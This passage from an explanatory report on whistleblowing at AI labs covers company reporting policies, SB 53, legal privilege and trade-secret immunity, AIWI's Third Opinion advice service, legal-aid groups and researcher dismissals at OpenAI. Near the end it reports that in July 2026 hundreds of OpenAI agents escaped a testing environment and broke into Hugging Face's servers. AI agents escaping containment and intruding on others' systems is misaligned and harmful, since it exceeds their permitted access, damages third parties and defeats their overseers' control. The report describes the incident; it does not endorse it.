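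AIWI is a campaigner, not a neutral assessor. Karl Koch, who leads it with Maximilian Nebl, argued in October 2026 in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that self-policing by labs is dangerous. The 13 recommendations are AIWI's own, and it counts a partly addressed one the same as a fully addressed one. But AIWI also called the policy more comprehensive than any other frontier AI company's, and the assessment's reviewers included a San Francisco employment lawyer and the business ethics professor Wim Vandekerckhove, who co-wrote the study of 868 advice-line cases.

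AIWI's comparison of the policy with SB 53 is more useful than the score. It found that OpenAI met the law's core structural requirements but made no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice of employees' rights or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to use the channel couldn't tell from the policy. On the other hand, OpenAI opens its anonymous line to all staff, while SB 53 requires this only for covered employees.

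Company policies also cover the engineer's problem poorly. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a comparison of labs by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, scored companies on whether their policies protect reports that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, or suppressed safety results. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 10, and OpenAI scored 2. OpenAI might still accept such a report as a safety concern or as misconduct, but its examples of each don't include this kind of deception.

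### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its reporting policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it was the first major AI company to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct.

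In the version that AIWI described, Anthropic employees could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concerned the officer. Research partners and organisations that evaluate models also seemed able to use the channel, though AIWI wanted to clarify this.

Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. The new version distinguishes informal outreach from a formal report and provides for quarterly updates to the board. Informal outreach suits someone who isn't sure whether a decision breaks the RSP, but a formal report is probably better for someone who wants the board to hear about it.

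The RSP has changed since then. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, while the February reporting policy corresponds to version 3.0. Employees can only report breaches of commitments that are still in the RSP, so the channel covers less when the company removes or weakens commitments. Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for retreating in version 3.0 from earlier commitments to pause development. An employee who thought this retreat was dangerous could not report it as a breach, because changing the policy does not breach it.

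It is also uncertain whether every violation of SB 53 would count as a breach of the RSP. Anthropic says on its transparency page, updated in July 2026, that it complies with the law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework covers the risk that a model will help with cyberattacks, but the page lists no RSP threshold for that risk. Someone who reports that Anthropic ignored its own rules on a model's hacking ability might therefore be reporting a violation of SB 53 but not a breach of the RSP.

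SB 53 entitles a covered employee to an anonymous channel for that report. Anthropic's transparency page lists three routes for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel specifically for RSP violations. Anthropic may accept the cyberattack report under one of its unpublished policies. In a Future of Life Institute survey, it said its whistleblowing policy covered lawbreaking, misleading statements about AI capabilities, and credible safety concerns that violate no policy. The policy it later published is much narrower.

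### The campaign to publish policies

Anthropic's decision followed several months of campaigning. AIWI began calling on labs to publish their whistleblowing policies at a Capitol Hill event for National Whistleblower Day on July 30, 2025. The campaign's backers included Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, Transparency International and the National Whistleblower Center, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025).

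The campaign grades companies on openness. At level 0 a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At level 1 it publishes the full policy, including who investigates, how long they have and how an employee can appeal. At level 2 it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, the outcomes, and the share of whistleblowers who later left. The grades measure only openness, so a company could reach level 2 even if its figures showed frequent retaliation. AIWI argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets, and notes that companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish theirs.

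Koch told Transformer that AIWI had offered, before and after the launch, to help the company that sent it a cease-and-desist letter. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately, and he said he remained comfortable with AIWI's legal position. Neither side has published the letter, so outsiders can't check whether the company had a legitimate complaint.

No lab had reached level 2 by early 2026. Anthropic had come closest by promising to monitor compliance with its policy and to arrange internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, Anthropic had earlier shared some information about use of the channel informally, as part of a review with METR. Other companies already publish such results. *AI Companies*, the open call from AIWI's campaign, cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

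### What the other labs publish

The Future of Life Institute found in late 2025 that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy. Google disagreed and pointed to its published Code of Conduct, which lists channels for complaints and forbids retaliation. In private answers to the institute, Google described a much stronger system than the one in the Code, with a final outcome within 90 days and a right to go to leadership and to regulators if the company misses its deadlines.

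The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google the highest average of any lab, 4.9 out of 10, just above OpenAI at 4.8 and Anthropic at 4.7. The institute used both published documents and what companies told it, so outsiders can't fully check the result. One reason for caution is that an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands, cited by AIWI, put Google in the bottom three.

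Meta's Code of Conduct links to a reporting line and mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", which the institute could not find. Meta's average in 2025 was 2.2. By July 2026 the institute considered Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company's conduct undermined it, chiefly because Meta was still enforcing its non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

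xAI averaged 1.0. It told the institute that its policy covered violations of law, and selected none of the broader safety categories on offer. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the people who made them, and it set no deadlines. The engineer with the misleading launch document might find no use for this channel unless the document broke a law.

The institute found no published whistleblowing policy at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Alibaba, another Chinese developer, mentions whistleblowing rules in its code of ethics. Neither the institute's index nor AIWI's scorecard covers Microsoft. AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels*, a review of seven labs, also found that the channels vary widely in what they cover, how well they protect staff and how independent the reviewers are.

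European rules may lead more companies to publish their whistleblower policies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives one example of a healthy risk culture as a company that informs its workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance on its website. This is not a strict duty to publish.

### Independence, appeals and enforceability

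A lab's lawyers represent the lab, so if an employee's report could expose the company to a lawsuit, the same legal team may have to assess the report and prepare the defence. OpenAI has reduced this conflict by giving the central role to Compliance, but Legal remains one of the recipients of misconduct reports, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department, HR and senior executives. In the institute's survey, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval, but OpenAI's published policy does not guarantee this.

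The people who receive concerns at OpenAI also investigate leaks. Its list of misconduct includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, mishandling restricted data and taking documents out of company systems unless the law protects this. Compliance and Security are among the teams that investigate such cases. An employee who attaches restricted test logs to a report, or admits discussing them with a friend at another lab, may give the company a reason to investigate them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over their handling of sensitive information, and says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

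The conflict at Anthropic is different. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a sensible recipient for technical complaints because the role requires knowledge of the RSP, but the officer will often have helped make the decision in question. Under the December version, reports about the officer went to the president. That dealt with the obvious case of personal wrongdoing, but it was less helpful when an employee disagreed with a decision that the whole leadership had approved.

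OpenAI offers employees who disagree with the outcome of a report no appeal and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance therefore effectively decides whether the committee hears about a concern raised through the Compliance channel. In 2025 OpenAI told the institute that staff could report to a board member or committee, but its January 2026 policy does not name the board as a recipient of reports. Employees can still go to an outside authority.

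An employee probably could not enforce a lab's promises in court. US technology companies' employment contracts commonly include terms that preserve at-will employment, and AIWI warns that an internal policy does not normally override them. AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's policy that would protect employees beyond what the law provides. OpenAI also did not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret, over its discussions of a report. A fired employee might need those discussions to prove why the company fired them.

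LawAI points out that California law protects internal reports of lawbreaking regardless of the policy. For dangers that break no law, SB 53 may give covered employees limited protection, but other staff may have only the company's promises to rely on. The reports that OpenAI handles less formally therefore often also have the weakest legal protection.

OpenAI's definitions narrow its promise a little further. The company protects concerns raised in good faith, but defines good faith as a reasonable belief, which is closer to the legal test of reasonable cause than to honesty alone. Its broad definition of retaliation includes isolating an employee but excludes "honest feedback or performance management".

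That exclusion is understandable, since a company has to be able to manage someone who has made a complaint, but it also covers the kind of retaliation that some staff fear most. In an anonymous AIWI survey, one lab employee expected that using an official channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another knew little about their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone attended training on internal whistleblowing. These few comments, collected by an organisation that helps whistleblowers, don't show how common such fears are. A lab could find out by surveying its own staff. The Future of Life Institute suggests a benchmark for good practice, which is that at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

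The institute's index also includes an extreme case of an internal channel failing, though it concerned sexual assault and not AI. In 2021 an Alibaba employee accused her manager and a client of assaulting her. The company ignored the complaints she made through its official channel, and fired the manager only after she made a public accusation that spread across its intranet and Chinese social media. It later fired her as well, for allegedly spreading false information, along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case.

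### Whether to report inside first

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group led by Stephen Kohn, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where the legal department handles the reports. It reasons, as quoted by AIWI, that company lawyers have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government and must act in the company's interest. Under the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, someone who reports a securities violation only to their employer is not protected by the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme. AIWI also cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, although most whistleblowers report internally first anyway.

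This advice comes from a lawyer who specialises in SEC cases, and it makes most sense for such cases. Someone with evidence of securities fraud can go to the SEC, but an engineer worried about a poorly tested model may find no agency with the expertise or the power to act before the launch. The Center also backed AIWI's campaign, so its position doesn't rule out wanting better internal channels.

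The labs argue for reporting internally first because colleagues have the context to judge a safety concern and the power to fix it. OpenAI particularly emphasizes hearing about problems early. If the engineer's report reaches the right person on Tuesday, the company can correct the launch document before releasing the model on Thursday. A regulator would struggle to get it corrected in that time. An internal report also exposes no secrets. Transformer's article suggests that good channels could catch problems before frustrated employees take documents elsewhere.

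Research on other industries gives the labs some support. In 2020 the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the amounts were lower. This suggests that many reports can be a healthy sign, since employees report more when they expect someone to listen, so a lab that receives no reports may have a channel its employees don't trust.

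The finding is a correlation, however. Companies with honest managers may attract more reports and also break fewer laws, without the reports preventing anything. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of safety at an AI lab, because many of the dangers that worry staff don't involve breaking the law. The study measures outcomes for companies but not for the people who reported, some of whom could lose their jobs even if an internal system saves the company millions.

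AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. Among those that had lost money to misconduct, a third had uncovered more than 80% of the losses through their reporting channels. EQS's commercial interest is a reason to treat the survey as weaker evidence than the study by Stubben and Welch.

The risk of reporting internally depends largely on whether the lab's leaders would want to know about the problem. If the engineer has found a mistake that would embarrass the company at launch, the company has its own reason to fix it, and an ordinary conversation will often be enough. The risk is higher if senior people approved the misleading wording to meet a deadline, because the engineer would then be asking the company to investigate its own leadership. AIWI suggests that employees first consider whether leaders would welcome the report, how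 the company has treated earlier critics, and what their own contracts and equity agreements allow. For a high-stakes concern, it recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating. The engineer could still use the Integrity Line the next day, with a better idea of what to put in the report and what to leave out.

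## Confidential advice from lawyers and independent experts

An engineer who looks for advice before escalating a concern needs to know what they may say, to whom, and with what protection. They also need to know whether what they have seen is dangerous or just how labs normally work. A whistleblower lawyer can answer the legal question but probably doesn't know how much a launch document can differ from the test logs before other researchers would call it misleading. A safety researcher may know that, but can't say whether looking at the logs would put the engineer in breach of contract.

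In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI's Karl Koch described an anonymous survey of people at leading AI companies. Roughly half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks, and more than 90% did not know of any whistleblower support organisation. Koch didn't say how many people had answered, and AIWI distributed the survey partly through its own network, so the percentages are only a rough guide. He also said that a senior member of one lab's safety staff rated uncertainty about judging risks as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower.

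The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had faced the same problem in late 2022, when he was one of a few dozen outsiders testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He found the supposedly safe version trivially easy to break, and the staff he dealt with would not answer his questions. He told friends who worked on AI safety about the situation, and one suggested going to OpenAI's board. Soon after he spoke to a board member, OpenAI removed him from the programme. He says OpenAI told him this was because he had talked to people outside the company. He thinks OpenAI would not have had that reason if he had sought advice anonymously, although it might still have removed him for going over people's heads. Most lab employees have income and equity at stake. Labenz had neither, and he says this made his situation relatively easy.

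### What a lawyer can keep secret

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep a confidential conversation with a lawyer out of legal proceedings if the client was seeking legal advice. If a lab sued an engineer who had consulted a lawyer, it could not normally make either of them reveal what they had discussed. The privilege usually covers a first consultation, even if the lawyer never takes the case.

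Attorney-client privilege protects what the engineer and their lawyer say to each other, but not the underlying facts. The lab's lawyers could still ask the engineer under oath whether they had copied the test logs, and the engineer could not refuse to answer just because they had told their own lawyer about it. The privilege doesn't cover advice on how to commit a crime or fraud. A client can also lose it by sharing the advice with friends or, in some courts, by writing to the lawyer from a work account that the employer monitors.

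A company's lawyers act for the company, even when they are friendly and the conversation is confidential. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell company lawyers during an internal investigation. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it and give the employee's statements to a prosecutor without asking the employee. Company lawyers often explain this at the start of such interviews, but an employee who hears only that the conversation is privileged could easily think the privilege protects them.

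### The trade secret immunity

Privilege affects whether anyone else can find out what an employee told a lawyer, but it doesn't settle whether the employee was allowed to reveal the company's secrets to the lawyer. Congress partly addressed this in 2016 by adding section 1833(b) to the U.S. Code's provisions on economic espionage and trade secrets. The section protects people from liability under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or a government official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

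The immunity applies even if the employee only suspects a violation. It covers investigation as well as reporting, so the employee can ask a lawyer to work out whether anyone has broken the law. It also applies to contractors and consultants. Someone who later sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can show the trade secret to their lawyer and use it in court, provided they file it under seal.

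Any contract on confidential information that an employer has signed or updated since May 2016 must mention the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that omits this can still sue, but it can't recover punitive-style damages or legal fees from an employee who never received the notice. Lab employees can look for this notice in their own contracts.

The immunity's main limit is that it covers only employees who suspect a violation of law. Someone at Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical lab who brings the cyberattack test results to a lawyer because the model is dangerous, without suspecting that anyone has broken the law, would not be covered. Such employees therefore have the least legal protection both when they report a danger and when they ask a lawyer about it.

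SB 53 has narrowed this gap in California, since a large developer that ignores its own safety framework now breaks the law. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the engineer's launch document overstates a test of whether the model can help build a biological weapon, the engineer can plausibly suspect a violation. If the test measured how often the model gives poor medical advice, SB 53 probably doesn't help, and the lawyer would need to look for another law, such as one on consumer deception.

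AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, is more optimistic. It suggests that a lab could be liable under existing computer crime laws if it knows how people are misusing its model and fails to add reasonable safeguards. That argument may be reasonable after misuse has occurred, but it is much weaker for a model that nobody has misused yet.

If the engineer shows a lawyer the test logs partly to negotiate a better severance package, the lab could also use the word "solely" to argue that the immunity doesn't apply. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the documents, and it covers only trade secret claims. A lab might still sue for breach of contract, though a court could well refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause against someone who had only consulted their own lawyer.

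The engineer can often get useful legal advice without testing these limits. A lawyer can read the employment contract, explain whom the engineer can report to with legal protection, and discuss the problem in general terms before seeing any logs.

### Whether the lawyer can bring in an expert

The immunity covers disclosures to lawyers and officials but not to AI researchers. To get round this, the lawyer can consult the researcher. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide to financial help, lawyers can bring technical experts into a case under attorney-client privilege, which protects those communications from subpoenas.

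Attorney-client privilege can extend to experts who help a lawyer advise a client, but only up to a point. The usual authority is *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's finances. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter. It also said that the privilege does not apply if the client is seeking the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

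That distinction is awkward for AI whistleblowers. If a lawyer needs a researcher to explain the engineer's logs before advising on SB 53, the arrangement looks quite like *Kovel*. But if the lawyer only forwards the question "Is this model dangerous?" and sends back the answer, a court could decide that the engineer was getting the researcher's advice through the lawyer. The lawyer would also need to consider whether sharing trade secrets with the researcher was lawful, since section 1833(b) does not mention experts.

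### How Third Opinion works

AIWI's approach is to keep confidential information out of the technical question altogether. It developed its advice service, Third Opinion, with a former OpenAI insider and launched it in late 2024. The service is free, and AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the process as follows:

The employee writes a question that would help them decide whether their concern is well founded, leaving out anything confidential and anything that could identify them or their employer. They submit it through GlobaLeaks, an open-source reporting tool, using the Tor network, which hides where a user is connecting from. AIWI recommends using a private computer and, if possible, a public network the employee doesn't regularly use. AIWI stores no email addresses, so it can't notify users of a reply. Instead, they get login details and have to keep checking for one.

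AIWI then arranges an anonymous call, with the camera off and no real names, to improve the question. To choose independent experts, it needs to know what type of organisation the employee works for, but not the organisation's name. Employees can suggest experts they trust but wouldn't dare to contact directly. By default, AIWI doesn't tell employees who the experts are, but they can insist that it share the question only with people whose identities they know.

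Before experts see the question, they must agree to keep confidential both the question and the fact that it came through Third Opinion. AIWI instructs the experts never to advise anyone to break a contract, and it relays their answers and any follow-up questions. The employee can stop at any time without giving a reason, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

Users are under no pressure to disclose anything afterwards. Many might conclude that nothing is wrong, which AIWI counts as a good outcome, and it says it shares the labs' interest in preventing false alarms. An employee who is still worried can ask AIWI to connect them with a lawyer, with whom they can discuss the confidential details. According to its *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, AIWI will then introduce the same experts to the lawyer where the law permits, so the employee would not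 have to find new ones.

### What happens to Tom's question

AIWI illustrates the service with Tom, a fictional employee of Omega AI Labs. The company doesn't publish its evals, the tests it runs on its models. Tom suspects this is inadequate for a company of its size, but he wonders if he is overreacting, and he doesn't want outsiders to learn about the practice. He asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?"

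After a call with AIWI, Tom's question becomes three separate questions. What considerations should determine whether a lab publishes its capability evals? When should it publish them or hold them back? What public precedents have leading labs set? Tom suggests two researchers, AIWI finds another, and the researchers answer over the next three weeks. Tom then uses their answers to argue for a policy change at work.

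The new version is safer because it no longer mentions "my lab". Anyone who read the original could guess that the writer's employer was not publishing its evals. The new version is also more useful to Tom. A researcher who knows nothing about Omega could only have answered the original with a general yes or no, but can now give a list of considerations, which Tom can check against facts that only he knows. The precedents may help him most, because a manager can dismiss one researcher's opinion more easily than evidence that three competitors already publish.

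But none of the experts has judged Omega's decision, so Tom, who doubted his own judgement, still has to decide how the criteria apply to it. If he has overlooked an important fact, such as a security reason for withholding one set of results, the experts can't point it out, because he asked them only a general question.

AIWI warns that the experts will use only public information to answer questions like the one about precedents. Labs that quietly decide against publishing their evals may leave no public record, so Tom could come away thinking that publication is more common than it is.

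### How precise the question should be

The engineer with the launch document would find it harder than Tom to write a safe question. Suppose the lab ran a biological weapons test five times and reported only the best result. Asking "Is it normal to report the best of five runs on a bioweapons test?" would get a useful answer, but it could identify the engineer, because perhaps only four people know about the five runs. Asking "How should labs report safety tests?" would identify nobody, but would probably get only general advice available in a textbook.

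The engineer might do better to ask how worrying it would be if a developer reported only its best result, and how the answer would change with the number of runs and the type of risk. The reply would cover the case of five runs without the engineer having mentioned that number. The experts would have more work to do, since they would have to think through cases that may not exist, and the approach works only if the engineer knows which details matter.

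AIWI suggests asking whether a knowledgeable colleague who saw the question could tell where it came from. That test may no longer be strict enough, because an AI tool could search all the relevant messages, which is more than any colleague could remember. According to a February 2026 report included in AIWI's case collection, *Anonymous Sources*, OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles about leaks, and it compared them with the internal material to find out who had access to the information.

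To identify an employee from their question, a company would first need to obtain it. AIWI doesn't publish questions, and experts promise not to share them. Experts may still let a question influence their research, as long as nobody could trace it to the service. AIWI also recommends that employees disguise their writing style with a language model running on their own computer. This makes the author harder to recognise, but the subject of the question could still reveal who they are.

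### Other weaknesses of the service

AIWI says that answers from Third Opinion may take several weeks, though it tries to move faster in urgent cases. One of its sample questions is what kind of non-disparagement agreement would be abnormal or possibly illegal, especially where vested equity is involved. Employees leaving OpenAI in early 2024 would have found the answer very useful, but some had seven days to sign such an agreement. Similarly, an expert's view on whether a week was long enough to test GPT-4o might have come after the launch.

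AIWI may also struggle to find a good expert, and it doesn't guarantee that it can. It excludes anyone with a meaningful connection to an organisation related to the employee's. But some of the people who know most about testing advanced models work for external evaluators, which need the labs' cooperation. When OpenAI removed Labenz, he asked whether it would also stop him from helping METR. By his account, OpenAI replied that it would consider whom METR worked with, and whether those people could be trusted, when METR's access came up for renewal. An evaluator who knew about this might prefer not to answer anonymous questions about a lab.

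AIWI is also not a law firm. Its directory tells people who ask for help choosing a support organisation not to describe their concern, because the conversation isn't privileged and could come out in later legal proceedings. The same is presumably true of a Third Opinion call. The service's main safeguard is collecting and keeping as little information as possible, which works only if the employee follows the rules. US law generally doesn't protect an employee who reveals confidential facts to AIWI or its experts, even if everyone involved promises to keep quiet.

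AIWI doesn't appear to have published figures on how many people have used Third Opinion, how long they waited or what they did afterwards. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether the service works as described. Even if it does, that wouldn't show that this kind of advice leads to better decisions. Low use wouldn't necessarily mean failure, since Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the most serious risks to notice them, and that perhaps dozens will ever have a highly critical concern to raise.

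### Countries that provide for advice before disclosure

Some countries' whistleblower laws cover seeking advice. In the UK, section 43D of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information while getting legal advice. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. A contract can't remove this protection.

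This matters for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A researcher there who believes that a model endangers people could give a solicitor the details without first identifying a crime, while a researcher in San Francisco with the same evidence would have to consider whether the trade secret immunity applied. But the British protection is much weaker for conversations with technical experts, which would normally fall under the rules for wider disclosures. Those rules require the worker to meet several further conditions and to have acted reasonably in all the circumstances.

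British workers can also call Protect, the charity whose advice line supplied the 868 cases that Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied. It handles about 3,000 cases a year for free, according to AIWI's directory, and can refer people to specialist lawyers.

The Netherlands goes further and provides the advice itself. Since 2016 its Whistleblowers Authority, a public body, has offered free and confidential advice to people who suspect wrongdoing at work. It keeps its advisers separate from its investigators, so a worker can ask what to do without starting an investigation. Dutch law also requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting procedure that lets staff consult an adviser in confidence. It must help a worried employee to know that the employer's own rules treat seeking advice as normal. The authority specialises in whistleblowing, though, so it could help the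 engineer decide where to report but probably couldn't help determine whether the lab had misused the test results.

The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive requires every member state to give people access to free, independent advice on reporting procedures, protection from retaliation and their rights. Each state can choose who provides it. Koch expected the directive to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026, which would bring many lab employees in Europe under it. The directive also protects "facilitators", people who confidentially help a whistleblower to report in a work-related context, such as colleagues or union representatives. An outside AI researcher might not qualify as a facilitator.

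None of these systems gives employees a clear right to show confidential material to a technical expert. Employees can get a better answer to the legal question under them than under American law, and are less likely to go without advice because they can't afford it. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop companies from using contracts to override the rights it creates, according to Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, a podcast with the lawyer Charlie Bullock. But those rights don't cover conversations with an outside researcher either.

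### Free lawyers for AI workers

American employees who want free legal advice depend mainly on nonprofits, partly because lawyers are expensive. AIWI's guide to financial help estimates that legal fees in a retaliation case commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000. Lawyers will sometimes work for a share of the award when a client has strong evidence of an offense such as securities fraud, but a safety concern that involves no lawbreaking offers no award.

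Three organisations that focus on technology or AI offer privileged advice before any disclosure, including an anonymous first consultation. They are Psst, which supports technology and government insiders; Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which runs a defence fund for AI safety whistleblowers; and The Signals Network, which has supported whistleblowers in several industries since 2017. AIWI's *Psst.org*, *LASST* and *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* describe what each one offers.

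| | Psst | LASST | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it can help | Worldwide | Legal issues in the United States | Worldwide |
| Pays for outside lawyers | To a limited extent | Yes | Yes |
| Pays for living costs, security or counselling | Yes | No | Yes, but not long-term living costs |
| What to put in the first message | Details of the concern, through an encrypted form, but no documents | A very general description, with nothing that might breach a duty of confidentiality | A short timeline, the help needed and the aim, but no documents |

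LASST is the most specialised option and can pay for technical consultants as part of a legal case, so it is the most obvious choice for an engineer who needs a lawyer and a researcher to look at the same logs. But it may no longer be taking cases. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last modified in April 2026, lists the fund as inactive, while AIWI still presents it as open. A third-party directory can easily be wrong, so an employee should check with LASST directly.

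Psst is the only one of the three that has built a tool for people who have only part of the evidence. An employee can deposit a concern in its encrypted "Safe" and either ask for a lawyer immediately or wait until someone else deposits something related. If that happens, Psst's lawyers contact each person separately, without revealing either one's identity to the other. This could have helped the Boeing employees who each knew about some of the hazards but not about one another.

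Psst leaves the company's name and the depositor's area of work unencrypted so that its legal team can find matches. That seems a reasonable compromise, but at a small lab those two facts could considerably narrow the list of possible depositors. TIME noted that the system depends on insiders' trust at a time when employers are monitoring their staff more closely. Psst's co-founder, Jennifer Gibson, has outlined a version in which a secure language model would do the matching, so that no person would read a deposit until there was a match.

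Gibson told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (*New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*) that Psst had received about 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of the Safe. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and the matching system had found at least one pair of employees with similar concerns. The requests came from across the technology industry and government, so the figures don't show how many AI lab employees asked for help. Psst's known cases include a former head of security at WhatsApp who is suing Meta over alleged security flaws, and a Microsoft employee who helped to expose the company's AI contracts with oil producers.

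Psst also offers slower and more cautious options, so the demand for its lawyers may mean that people usually seek help only once their situation is urgent. It may also reflect who contacts an organisation known for its lawyers, since someone with a purely technical doubt might never think of calling Psst.

These groups are small. Psst had five employees and a network of outside lawyers in August 2025, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. It aims to arrange a consultation within five days, much faster than the several weeks Third Opinion may need, and offers a Signal number for more urgent cases.

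Larger and older organisations may also help. AIWI's directory includes Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and gets about half its cases from the technology sector. It also lists the Government Accountability Project, which has defended more than 8,000 whistleblowers over four decades. AIWI acknowledges that most such groups have no in-house AI experts and offers to supply some.

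AIWI recommends contacting one organisation at first, because each additional person who knows about a case increases the risk of a leak. If that organisation can't help, it can refer the employee to another, with the employee's consent. Employees facing a deadline may need to contact several at once, in which case AIWI suggests telling each organisation about the others.

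## Dismissals at OpenAI after contact with outside researchers

A lab employee can lose their job for talking to an outside expert. OpenAI fired a safety researcher in 2024 after he sent a document to people outside the company for comment. In autumn 2026 it fired three more during an inquiry into a suspected leak to an outside researcher. Both times OpenAI said it was enforcing its rules on confidential information, and the researchers said or suspected that it was punishing them for raising concerns.

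### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. He wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak and took it to board members. In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was not clear at the time what they had allegedly leaked.

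Aschenbrenner gave his account that June. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's main official reason for firing him was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He shared it with three outside researchers and considered it benign, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said that OpenAI staff often asked outsiders for comments on safety ideas at that time, and that he had checked the document for sensitive material before sharing it. He also said the company had told him that the security memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning".

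If that is right, Aschenbrenner might have received only a warning for the document, and he was fired because of the memo to the board. Mowshowitz thought it sounded like retaliation against a whistleblower and had seen no denial when he wrote. The next month, OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. Aschenbrenner is the only source for the remark about the memo.

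Company politics may also have contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who reportedly had a key role in the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. About 95% of staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return, but Aschenbrenner appears not to have, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

### The Hugging Face incident and METR's investigation

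In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and later let the external evaluator METR investigate.

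For the investigation, two METR staff and one researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. One of the three was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had publicly called for an investigation. METR hired him on contract to help with the logs.

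OpenAI's main technical contact for METR was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. The most detailed account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. He says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack workspace and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

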